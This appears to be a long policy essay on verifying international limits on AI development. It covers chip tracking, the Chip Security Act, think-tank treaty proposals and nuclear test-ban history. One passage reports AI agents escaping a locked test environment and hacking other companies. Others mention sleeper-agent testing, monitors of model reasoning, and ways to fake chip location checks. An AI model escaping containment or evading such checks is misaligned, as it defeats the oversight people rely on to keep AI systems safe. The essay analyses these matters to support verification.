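Neither step limits AI development or has an announced means of checking. An incident channel carries only what a government chooses to report. To check the military pledge, a verifier would have to find out whether an officer really made a decision, and no method for monitoring data centres can show that.

The dialogue may be more useful. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes that officials use it to discuss which verification technologies each country would accept and whether the two countries or a third party should do the checking. They could do this before either government agrees to a limit.

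### Five arguments for starting now

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | The tools need years of work. Governments may want an agreement sooner than that. | Engineers who wait for a political decision will finish too late. |
| More possible agreements | Rivals refuse deals that they cannot check, or can check only by exposing secrets. Better tools catch more cheating and reveal less. | Better tools make some impossible deals possible. |
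| Narrower limits | An agreement can treat two activities differently only if monitors can tell them apart. Today they often cannot. | Better tools let governments restrict dangerous work and leave the rest alone. |
| Readiness after a crisis | A crisis could suddenly make governments want limits. The mood may pass, or produce rushed laws, before engineers can build anything. | Engineers should have tested tools ready beforehand. |
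| Commercial value | Companies have their own reasons to prove how they use their chips. | Some of the spending pays off even without a treaty. |

The lead-time argument depends on dates that nobody knows. IFP cites statements by the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that point to full automation of AI research by 2028. It also cites a simple forecast by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which AI can do more than 99% of research tasks by 2032. Harack and colleagues thought that verifying rules on data-centre computation would take about five years of serious effort. That effort has hardly begun, since the field has barely 50 people by IFP's optimistic count. If it started in earnest now, the tools would be ready around the end of 2031, about three years late on the companies' dates and roughly on time on METR's. Waiting would delay them further. But if the companies are right,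 even starting today is not enough, and governments would have to manage with whatever tools worked in 2028.

Of the arguments for building verification now, Coe and Vaynman's theory supports the one that it would make more agreements possible. This conclusion is modest, because governments may not pursue an agreement even when it is possible. For example, the Trilateral Initiative made a deal on plutonium possible, but the governments then lost interest.

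Narrower limits matter more for AI than they did for nuclear testing, because the same chips do both dangerous and useful work. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a blogger's survey of the field, David (in Somerville) (2026) writes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that verification tools would let the data centres reopen. How much could reopen depends on the tools. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) notes that checking whether chips run only permitted models would suit a complete pause on training. Checking the training itself is harder but would let some of it continue.

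In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a narrower limit. They would cap the compute a company uses to make AI more capable and move the excess to serving customers and safety research. Their hypothetical company uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% for customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. A shutdown would also stop the dangerous research, but customers would lose their service. The cap's weakness is that auditors would have to tell capability research from safety research. A power meter cannot do that when both involve training models, so auditors would need records, code or interviews.

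Events in July 2026 offer some support for the argument about readiness. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week later, and a member of Congress endorsed it a week after that, citing such incidents (Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). IFP worries that a worse crisis would lead to crude measures, such as a broad ban on new data centres. The history of the test ban also supports preparation, since seismologists' early work probably saved the negotiators time they could not spare. But the July breach led to a petition and some statements without producing a limit, so a crisis would have to be much worse to lead to one.

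As an example of verification's commercial value, IFP suggests that companies could prove to one another that none of them trains models on research into making viruses more dangerous. A company may accept a precaution that would be too expensive to take alone if it can verify that its rivals are taking it too. Yet IFP also describes the most promising tools as "too far from commercialization for industry to solve on its own". Both claims can be true, because customers will probably pay for some useful parts of verification but not the ones that a treaty between rivals would most need. Companies already sell chips that protect customers' data, for example, but few customers would pay for a network tap built to withstand sabotage by a foreign government.

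### Do limits have to wait for the tools?

IFP argues that governments wanting a reliable international agreement today would probably need "intrusive or aggressive measures" such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. It warns that without better technology, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are willing to use such measures. MIRI believes that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025) presents its researchers' draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would be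 strict even by 2025 standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The coalition would also prohibit research aimed at superintelligence, and the halt might last for decades.

To enforce this, intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored facility than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips provide, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips inside those facilities.

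A hidden cluster within the 16-chip limit would be a slow way to break the ban. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 chips would need roughly two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But they would pass 10²² in about a week, so counting chips could not by itself stop people from starting smaller runs without approval.

Scher and colleagues thought the plan would be "technically sufficient" to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's leaders, adds that dangerous clusters were large enough in August 2025 for governments to find them all without much difficulty. That claim is optimistic, because outside observers can learn little about small or disguised sites.

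The table compares IFP's approach, targeted pacing, with the MIRI researchers' halt.

| Question | Targeted pacing | Immediate halt |
|---|---|---|
| What should governments limit? | Automated AI research that passes an agreed risk threshold | All large training runs, and research aimed at superintelligence |
| What can monitors do today? | Inspect on a large scale or confirm a shutdown | Find chips, gather them in known places and inspect them |
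| What would new tools add? | The ability to limit dangerous work without stopping the rest | More permitted uses and fewer inspections |
| How costly is a broad halt? | Possibly very costly, because it delays cures and economic growth | Less costly than a substantial risk of extinction |

The two groups agree on most of the technical facts. Both think that governments could inspect data centres soon and that the more precise methods are not ready. They disagree about whether the danger is great enough to justify a broad and intrusive halt. Scher and colleagues at MIRI consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, so they would accept inspectors in every large data centre and give up a great deal of useful AI. IFP takes the risks seriously but finds them hard to measure, and it thinks that a decision to slow AI should not be "taken lightly". IFP would have little reason to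 wait for better tools if it came to share the MIRI researchers' estimate of the danger, while the researchers, if persuaded of IFP's estimate, would think a halt lasting decades gave up far too much and would join IFP in wanting narrower limits.

Both groups still want the tools and agree that the research should be done, but they disagree about whether a limit should wait for it. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work concludes that research done now would make verification more secure, with "less costly tradeoffs".

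### Objections and replies

Many critics think that the real obstacle is political will. The history of the test ban supports this view, since a nearly complete monitoring network did not persuade the holdouts to ratify. Axios notes that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to hopes for AI, and that American officials fear falling behind China. Scher and colleagues concede that the will for their treaty does not exist. The best reply is that politics can change faster than engineers can build, and being ready is cheap. In an example where all the numbers are invented, suppose five years of development cost $200 million, and there is only a 5% chance that governments will want an agreement while the tools are still useful. The spending breaks even if having the tools would then be worth $4 billion. A data centre with $10 billion of hardware that lasts five years loses about $2 billion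 in value a year, so the tools would be worth $4 billion if they kept two such centres open for a year. This argument fails if the chance of an agreement is close to zero, or if engineers build tools for the wrong agreement.

Preparation can also become an excuse for doing nothing else. In 1984 governments let seismologists rehearse monitoring a test ban that diplomats could not even agree to discuss. According to The AI Daily Brief, some people in AI safety thought the July statement was still "soft-pedaling". Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate.

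Supporters of building now can answer that governments do not need new verification tools to regulate AI at home. IFP thinks a country may already be able to enforce rules on its own companies by threatening legal action, but worries that such rules would help Chinese competitors. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less advanced models to copy or steal. If they are right, the lack of verification tools is a poor reason to delay domestic rules, even though it is a reason to delay a treaty with a rival.

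The objection about surveillance and power is harder to answer. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse a system that centralises AI hardware and tracks researchers. They reply that the alternative is worse, because a private company might build superintelligence controlled by perhaps ten people or fewer. They also suggest safeguards such as shared international control and narrow legal powers. Their reply will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon. For everyone else, a better answer is to monitor only large data centres, not people or small computers.

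That line may be hard to maintain. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that each year developers need about a third as much computing as the year before to train a model of a given ability. If the 16-chip limit had to shrink at that rate, it would fall below one chip within three years. IFP thinks the computing needed may fall tenfold a year or more, which would bring the limit below one chip in less than two years. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research partly to stop this, but inspectors would then have to monitor thousands or tens of thousands of scientists. So monitoring would have to extend to ordinary computers or to people, unless the limits were loose enough to allow some progress.

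Some companies and governments will worry most about their secrets. Scher and colleagues list leaks among the drawbacks of their plan, and human inspections of data centres probably carry the greatest risk of them. The objection is therefore partly an argument for building better tools. IFP mentions meters that record only a few measurements, and "AI inspectors" that would examine sensitive files, report only whether someone had broken the agreement, and then have their memory wiped. Both sides would have to trust the inspecting model, though, and IFP itself wants the US government to test American AI systems for "sleeper agents", or hidden behaviour planted by an attacker. In the same report, IFP recommends more American spying on Chinese AI companies and tighter export controls, so Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that an American monitoring device was there to collect intelligence.

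Finally, AI may advance faster than people can build verification tools. At the threefold rate, a developer in December 2026 needs about a quarter of the chips that the same model would have taken in August 2025. Scher and colleagues add that delay would leave inspectors with more chips to find, and perhaps secret government sites. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would also have to control who runs it, which is more invasive than controlling training. AI can help engineers design tools faster, but it will do less to speed up installing equipment in thousands of buildings or persuading a rival to trust that equipment.

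Advocates can fairly reply that a shrinking window is a reason to start sooner, but they also need a plan in case verification isn't ready in time. IFP wants intelligence agencies to learn now where foreign competitors keep their chips and how they use them, so that governments could still make a cruder deal. The MIRI researchers' inspections would serve the same purpose. Both plans depend on finding the chips, which can start before anyone has perfected a way to check what the chips are doing.

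## Can chip tracking built for export controls serve a treaty?

The United States has begun to track AI chips to stop smuggling. American export controls restrict which advanced chips companies may sell to China. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs NVIDIA, told senators he believed smugglers were getting computers with his company's chips into China anyway, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. A treaty could reuse many of the methods for catching those smugglers, but it could not simply adopt the American system, which leaves out chips inside the United States and chips that China makes for itself.

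### Registries, inventories and signal delay

A chip registry lists each chip's serial number, owner and location, much as a vehicle registry does for cars. Owners have to report every sale, move and disposal, but they can lie, so whoever keeps the registry needs a way to check their reports.

One way to track chips is a physical inventory. Auditors visit a data centre and check the chips' serial numbers against the list to see if any are missing. This shows exactly where the chips are, but only on the day of the visit. An operator with two sites could move chips from one to the other and show auditors the same ones twice, if enough time passed between the visits.

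A chip's location can be checked by signal delay every day without a visit. A landmark server, which is a server at a known place, sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. In general, a round trip of *t* milliseconds puts the chip within 100*t* km.

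This is an upper bound on the distance, not an address. Cables rarely run straight, network equipment holds messages up, and the chip needs time to reply. A chip that takes 10 milliseconds might be 900 km away or in the next town. A cheater can add delay, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. (Radio signals cover about 300 km per millisecond, so someone with a private radio link could reply within 10 milliseconds from up to 1,500 km away.)

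For export controls, a rough bound on a chip's location is often enough. Singapore is about 2,600 km from Shenzhen, so a reply by fibre from a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds to reach a server in Singapore. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip isn't in Shenzhen. Hanoi is harder because it is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. A server there would need a reply in little more than a millisecond to rule out China, and on a busy network, a chip that is where its owner says it is might fail that test. Using several servers helps because each reply time limits the chip to a circle around that server, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

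Timing proves only that something nearby replied. A smuggler could ship the chip to China and leave an ordinary computer behind to reply in its place. The chip therefore has to prove its identity, using a secret key stored where its owner can't read it. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server checks the signature against the registry. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance, and forwarding the number to China and back would take too long.

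The check fails if someone extracts the key, because any computer could then impersonate the chip. Signing also takes time, and if it takes 3 milliseconds, the circle grows by 300 km. The server could subtract those 3 milliseconds, but then a cheater who signs faster could answer from farther away.

A chip that stops replying may be broken, unplugged or on its way to a smuggler, so someone may have to inspect the site in person. A successful check doesn't show who is using the chip. For example, a Chinese company can rent chips in another country over the internet without moving any of them. The US Commerce Department announced a separate rule on such remote access in November 2026.

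### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on advanced chips before export. By July, a redraft (U.S. House of Representatives, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*, 2025) had extended the deadline to a year and let the department choose among several methods. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to a press release (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, *UNANIMOUS*).

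In June, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding a revised version to the annual defence bill. It would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether anyone has illegally diverted them to a country such as China. The mechanism could be any of these:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps control of them or another body the department considers reliable
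- location checks that use a trusted landmark server
- another method, or a combination, that the department thinks gives significant confidence

An exporter might therefore never have to use signal delay. The department would have 210 days to recommend mechanisms to Congress, 270 days to propose rules, and a year to make them final. It would review possible improvements within two years and could take two more years to require them. If the Act became law at the end of December 2026, the first requirements would be due by the end of 2027, and the improved ones might not arrive until the end of 2030.

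The reporting requirement became weaker between March and June. The committee's March text, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, said the final rule must require companies to report chips that fail a check. The June text says only that the rule "may" require this. The department also may, but need not, keep a record of every exported chip's location and user.

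Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, wants that record to be compulsory because treaty inspectors could use it later. Rehman also objects to "periodic" audits because an operator who knows the date can move things before the auditors arrive. The text doesn't rule out surprise visits, so the department could fix this without a change in the law.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had responded in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did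 not respond to a request for comment.

Foster wants the bill to pass, which is a reason for some caution about his account, but it is plausible because NVIDIA already sells chips that can prove their identity. His account also doesn't fully contradict the association's, since a company might easily make a chip respond to a landmark server but still be unable to stop a skilled smuggler from faking the response.

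Other critics fear that the mechanisms would make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares them with the Clipper chip, an encryption device the US government promoted in the 1990s that gave officials a way to listen in. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in it, and only one commercial phone ever used it. The comparison is imperfect, because a location check need not give anyone access to the data on a chip. But any new software that accepts messages from outside is something else attackers can try to exploit.

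CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, overstates its protections in reply to critics by saying it "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The June text says that nothing in it directs the department to require a mechanism that hinders a chip, such as a kill switch, or that meaningfully weakens its cybersecurity. It leaves the department's other enforcement powers unchanged. Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which operators would need a licence to run advanced chips and a chip could not connect until someone had verified it. A foreign buyer could reasonably see these requirements as close to a kill switch.

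On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled for the first time that he supported adding the Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. But as of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final package, so neither chamber had voted on it and the wording could still change.

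### NVIDIA's tracking software

NVIDIA announced its own tracking tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reported that NVIDIA had already shown the tool privately. Its location feature indicates which country a chip is in, according to Wccftech. Installation was optional, so the tool was a weak defence against smuggling, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out.

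The tool is free and works with NVIDIA's recent data-centre chips. A small program on the customer's machine collects data from the chips and sends it to NVIDIA's cloud service, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*. NVIDIA has published the program's code so that customers can see what it collects.

On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, NVIDIA made the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. They will have to use it to confirm the identity and location of their NVIDIA products for Commerce Department audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

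A smuggler will not install the program, so it is better at showing that chips are missing than at finding them. If a cloud company has bought 10,000 chips and only 9,000 of them report, auditors know to ask about the other 1,000. The program also covers only part of the market, since the November requirement does not apply to American cloud companies or to foreign customers that aren't neoclouds.

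Fleet Intelligence collects much more than a treaty's location check would need, including how busy the chips are and how much power they use. Customers may welcome this because it helps them run their data centres, but it would give an American company a continuous record of a rival government's computing activity. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, that information could violate the security requirement even if both sides were willing to reveal their chips' locations. A treaty version would have to send nothing except the chip's signed reply and the time it took.

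### China's objections

Chip tracking was a diplomatic problem before anyone required it. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. It mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors and soon adopted the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

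A year later, as senators prepared to add the three chip bills to the defence bill, the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. Its spokesperson said that damaging supply chains "serves no one's interest" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The embassy was objecting to the whole package, which also included a bill to ban sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and another to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Its statement is therefore weak evidence about whether China would accept location checks that also applied to American chips. The 2025 questioning is more worrying for a treaty, because it concerned what might be hidden inside a chip. China could use such suspicions as a bargaining tool, but they aren't absurd. The United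 States restricts telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei for similar reasons, and would be very unlikely to let a Huawei server send messages to the chips in American data centres.

### What a treaty could reuse

Export enforcement and a treaty need to cover different chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, wants a tag on "any chip that leaves the United States", as Faisal quotes her. The June text excludes chips that stay in the country.

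Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power, using invented numbers: 60 in the United States, 25 from American-designed chips in other countries, and 15 from Chinese-made chips in China. The Act could cover at most the 25. It would cover fewer at first, because the requirement applies when someone exports or transfers a chip. Chips already installed abroad could stay outside it for years. A treaty limiting American and Chinese training runs would mostly concern the other 75 units.

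A treaty would also need more exact locations. Export officials want to know whether a chip is in China, but treaty inspectors would need to know whether it is in a declared building. To place a chip within 1 km by signal delay, the server would need a reply in 10 microseconds, a thousandth of the time in the first example. Producing a signature can take longer than that. Inspectors would therefore need either a server inside or beside the building, or other methods such as seals, cameras and inventories.

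| Part of the system | In export enforcement | In a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | The Commerce Department may record exported chips | Both sides declare all their chips, including those at home |
| Landmark servers | A party the department trusts runs them | Each side runs its own, or they run them together |
| Identity keys | The chip's designer installs them | Both sides check that no chips have copied or unlisted keys |
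| Audits | The department or approved companies check foreign sites | Each side inspects the other's sites at short notice |
| Failed checks | American officials investigate and impose penalties | The parties follow agreed steps for repairs, questions and visits |

Distance measurement needs the least adaptation. A Chinese server near an American data centre could time replies as well as an American one, and neither government can speed up the signal. The identity keys are harder to share. China would have to trust that NVIDIA had listed every chip it made, so inspectors would need production records from the factories. The United States would want the same records from Chinese chipmakers, but export enforcement gives it no way to obtain them.

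Experience of running the system could be more valuable than the equipment. If officials checked a million chips a day and 0.1% of the compliant ones failed, they would have about 1,000 false alarms daily. Negotiators can't write a fair procedure for failed checks until someone has measured the false-alarm rate. The June text would also require the Commerce Department to estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms on a large scale. Smugglers would attack the system for money, which would test it more harshly than most laboratory trials do, but withstanding those attacks would not prove that it could resist a government.

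The Act would do less to help inspectors learn what chips are used for. Under its earlier wording, still visible in the July 2025 redraft, the department was to study "workload verification methods", but that phrase is missing from the June 2026 text.

The test ban offers some encouragement, because Project Vela was also a national programme and its seismology later proved useful to a treaty. But Vela did not require the Soviet Union to put American instruments in its own equipment, or punish anyone for what the instruments found. Chip tracking, by contrast, is part of an effort to keep China behind. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act, its chairman said, "This is about winning the AI Arms Race" (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). If American negotiators later described the same landmark servers as neutral, Chinese negotiators could quote that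 statement to dispute the claim.

IFP, which recommends both tighter chip controls and verification talks with China, argues that a larger American lead would provide time and leverage. That may be right, since a government short of chips has more reason to accept a limit on everyone's supply. But a shortage also gives China a reason to make more of its own chips, and the United States would have no registry of those.

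The two policies conflict most directly over smuggled chips. A treaty would require China to declare every advanced chip it has, including smuggled ones. Their serial numbers would help American investigators trace who bought them and where they went missing, and prosecute the suppliers. China would therefore have a strong incentive to leave those chips off its list, and if it did, the treaty would begin with a false declaration. The United States could promise not to use treaty data for export enforcement, or offer an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date. Either would be hard to get through Congress, which wants tracking to catch smugglers.

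## What gets locked in when the system comes before the terms?

Engineers who build a verification system before governments agree on terms have to guess what the terms will be. Some wrong guesses are easy to correct, but others become locked in, or hard to change, because equipment, institutions or negotiating positions have come to depend on them. American chip tracking could cause this kind of lock-in if a treaty reused its registry of exported chips.

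The table separates four kinds of lock-in.

| What gets locked in | Why it is hard to change | Test-ban example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Limits, instruments and past records all use it | Seismic magnitude as a stand-in for explosive yield | Number of training operations |
| Equipment | Replacing it takes money, time and the host's consent | Stations at sites listed in the treaty | Security features inside chips |
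| Institution | Procedures and voting rules are already in place | A Commission in which holdouts help write the manuals | An auditor that AI companies chose and pay |
| Negotiating position | Giving up an agreed figure looks like a concession or a trick | The 1958 network design | The first threshold that governments announce |

A negotiating position can get locked in before anyone has built anything, as happened in the first serious attempt at a test ban.

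### The Geneva network of 1958

In April 1958 an American government panel reported that 24 stations in the Soviet Union could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons, according to Console. The main evidence was a single explosion, the Rainier test. That July, scientists from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban.

They quickly agreed about most kinds of test. Explosions in the air or on the ground give off sound, radio waves and radioactive debris, and explosions in the ocean send sound a long way through the water. Underground tests were harder to agree on. The British delegation proposed 160 to 170 land-based control posts, each with about ten seismometers. Between 100 and 110 would be on the continents, 20 on large islands and 40 on small ones. The final design added about ten ships, for a total of some 180 posts.

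The experts expected this network to identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as an explosion of 5 kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to investigate the other 10%. Soviet scientists thought that would mean about 20 events a year and American scientists thought about 100, so they disagreed widely about how many earthquakes of that size to expect. They still signed a common report in August. The next day, President Eisenhower proposed treaty talks, which opened on 31 October with the network as their starting point.

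That same month the United States carried out several more underground tests in Nevada. The new recordings showed that explosions produced weaker seismic waves than the experts had assumed. The direction of the ground's first movement, which the experts had planned to use to tell explosions from earthquakes, was also harder to read. American scientists now thought the network could do at about 20 kilotons what the report had said it could do at 5.

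Earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so a small error in signal strength matters a great deal. If a 5-kiloton explosion is 0.3 units weaker than expected, about twice as many earthquakes match it (10^0.3 ≈ 2). The American estimate of 100 doubtful events a year would then rise to about 200, even if the network identified the same proportion of earthquakes.

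The American delegation presented the new data in January 1959. The Soviet delegation refused to reopen a question that the experts had settled. The Soviets had some reason to suspect a pretext, since the Americans had agreed to a figure in August and rejected it five months later.

Then Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity. The blast pressure spreads over a wide area of wall, and if the rock flexes instead of cracking, much less energy leaves as seismic waves. Latter thought the signal might shrink by a factor of about 300. The later salt-dome experiment in Mississippi suggests this was too high, but even the factor of 70 found there was enough to invalidate the claims made for the network. Scientists from both sides met again in Geneva in late 1959 but could not agree on a report.

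In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban only those underground nuclear tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, then thought to correspond to about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union agreed, provided that both sides also stopped smaller tests for a time. The two sides were close to a deal, but in May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane and the planned summit collapsed. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. In early 1963 the two governments were still negotiating the number of inspections.

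The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. It created no international monitoring network, because each side could watch for the banned tests with its own instruments. The experts of 1958 had thought tests in the atmosphere and the oceans would be easy to detect. The limits followed what monitors could measure, and the nuclear powers moved their testing underground and continued it for decades.

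The premature design was one of several reasons. Weapons laboratories wanted to keep testing, Soviet leaders thought inspectors would spy, and some of the Americans who studied muffling opposed a ban and were looking for ways around it. A better estimate in 1958 would not have removed these other reasons, but it would have prevented a year of argument in the talks about whether the Americans were acting in good faith.

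The pessimists of 1959 may have been wrong too. Console reports that, judging by other networks, the Geneva system could have monitored the whole world down to magnitude 3 rather than 4. Under the yield formula for the hard rock at Semipalatinsk, magnitude 3 corresponds to an unmuffled explosion of about 12 tonnes and magnitude 4 to about 250 tonnes. Detecting an event that small is much easier than identifying it, however. Both the original promise and the pessimistic correction were based on too few explosions, and nobody built the network that could have tested them.

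### What the test-ban treaty fixed in writing

The negotiators of the 1990s knew far more because of the long trials by the Group of Scientific Experts, and they wrote much of that knowledge into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Article IV names the four monitoring technologies, and an annex lists the stations, mostly with their coordinates. These details specified exactly what the Preparatory Commission had to build and protected the network from governments that might later try to keep a station off their territory, but they also made some changes very hard.

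| Change | After entry into force | Before entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Add a fifth monitoring technology | Full amendment | Research, and use by individual states |
| Move a listed station | Simplified procedure | Members can approve another site provisionally, but the annex stays as it is |
| Add an inspection technique outside the treaty's list | Full amendment | Trials in exercises |
| Replace software or instruments of a permitted kind | Normal decisions of the organisation | Normal decisions of the Commission |

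A full amendment needs the support of a majority of the parties, and a single vote against defeats it. A simplified procedure covers administrative and technical changes to certain parts of the treaty's protocol. The Executive Council recommends a change, and the change passes if no party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, the conference of all the parties decides.

The treaty's negotiators expected technology to improve. They named satellites and sensors that detect an explosion's electromagnetic pulse as possible additions, and committed the parties to examine them. They required 40 of the 80 radionuclide stations to detect radioactive noble gases as well as particles, and told the parties to decide at their first annual conference how to extend this to the other stations. They also provided for a review of the treaty, including new science, ten years after entry into force. All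 of these provisions take effect only when the treaty enters into force. If that had happened in 2001, as it would have under the chemical weapons treaty's rule, the first review would have been due in about 2011.

The Commission has had plenty of freedom within the four technologies. Console puts the daily flow of data at 3.1 megabytes in the experts' 1991 trial and 36 gigabytes today, an increase of more than 11,000 times that required no amendment. Moving a station is harder than changing software. Aust and colleagues describe how the Commission needs an agreement with each host country, and how these agreements often run into legal and financial trouble. A ministry may also take a long time to assign a station its radio frequency. Moving a station to a better site in another country means repeating these steps.

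Procedures may prove harder to change than either. The Commission drafts the operating manuals, which the first conference of the parties has to approve. By then, officials will have worked with the drafts for decades. States that have never ratified the treaty have also helped the Commission write rules that will bind others.

### Counting training operations

No treaty text has yet locked in a unit of measurement for AI, but many proposals and laws limit or regulate models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. This number is convenient because it can be estimated from how many chips ran and for how long. It is also a poor guide to what the model can do.

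The ability of a model depends on the number of operations *C* and on how much the developer gets out of each one. If efficiency improves by a factor *a* every year, a run of *C* operations after *t* years is worth

*E* = *C* × *a*^*t*

operations using the original methods. Take the MIRI researchers' proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations and the threefold yearly gain that they cite. After two years, a permitted run is worth 9 × 10²⁴ operations. It would match DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) after only 15 months. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They would let the parties change the thresholds later, and they set them low because nobody knows how much training is dangerous.

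Existing thresholds may already be going out of date. California's 2025 law on frontier AI draws its line at 10²⁶ training operations, a number American officials picked in 2023, when it was above the training compute of any known model. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. The law also counts later fine-tuning, so some of these models may still cross the line, but a threshold meant for the most powerful models could now miss some of them.

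Developers first pretrain a model to predict a huge amount of text, then improve it through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks such as coding and mathematics and is rewarded for success. A limit on operations can include reinforcement learning if its drafters say so, but it can't easily include the computing that a finished model uses to reason at length before answering, because that isn't training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared and the leading labs turned to reinforcement learning. A 2023 treaty that counted only pretraining operations would have missed much of the development that followed.

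### OpenAI and Anthropic on perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a different unit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. A model gives each possible next token a probability. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, the perplexity over *N* tokens is

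exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ)

A model that gives the right token a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss, and lower is better for both.

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and of one unreleased model. He suggested that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross one until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. His example of a suitable milestone was a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting major new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

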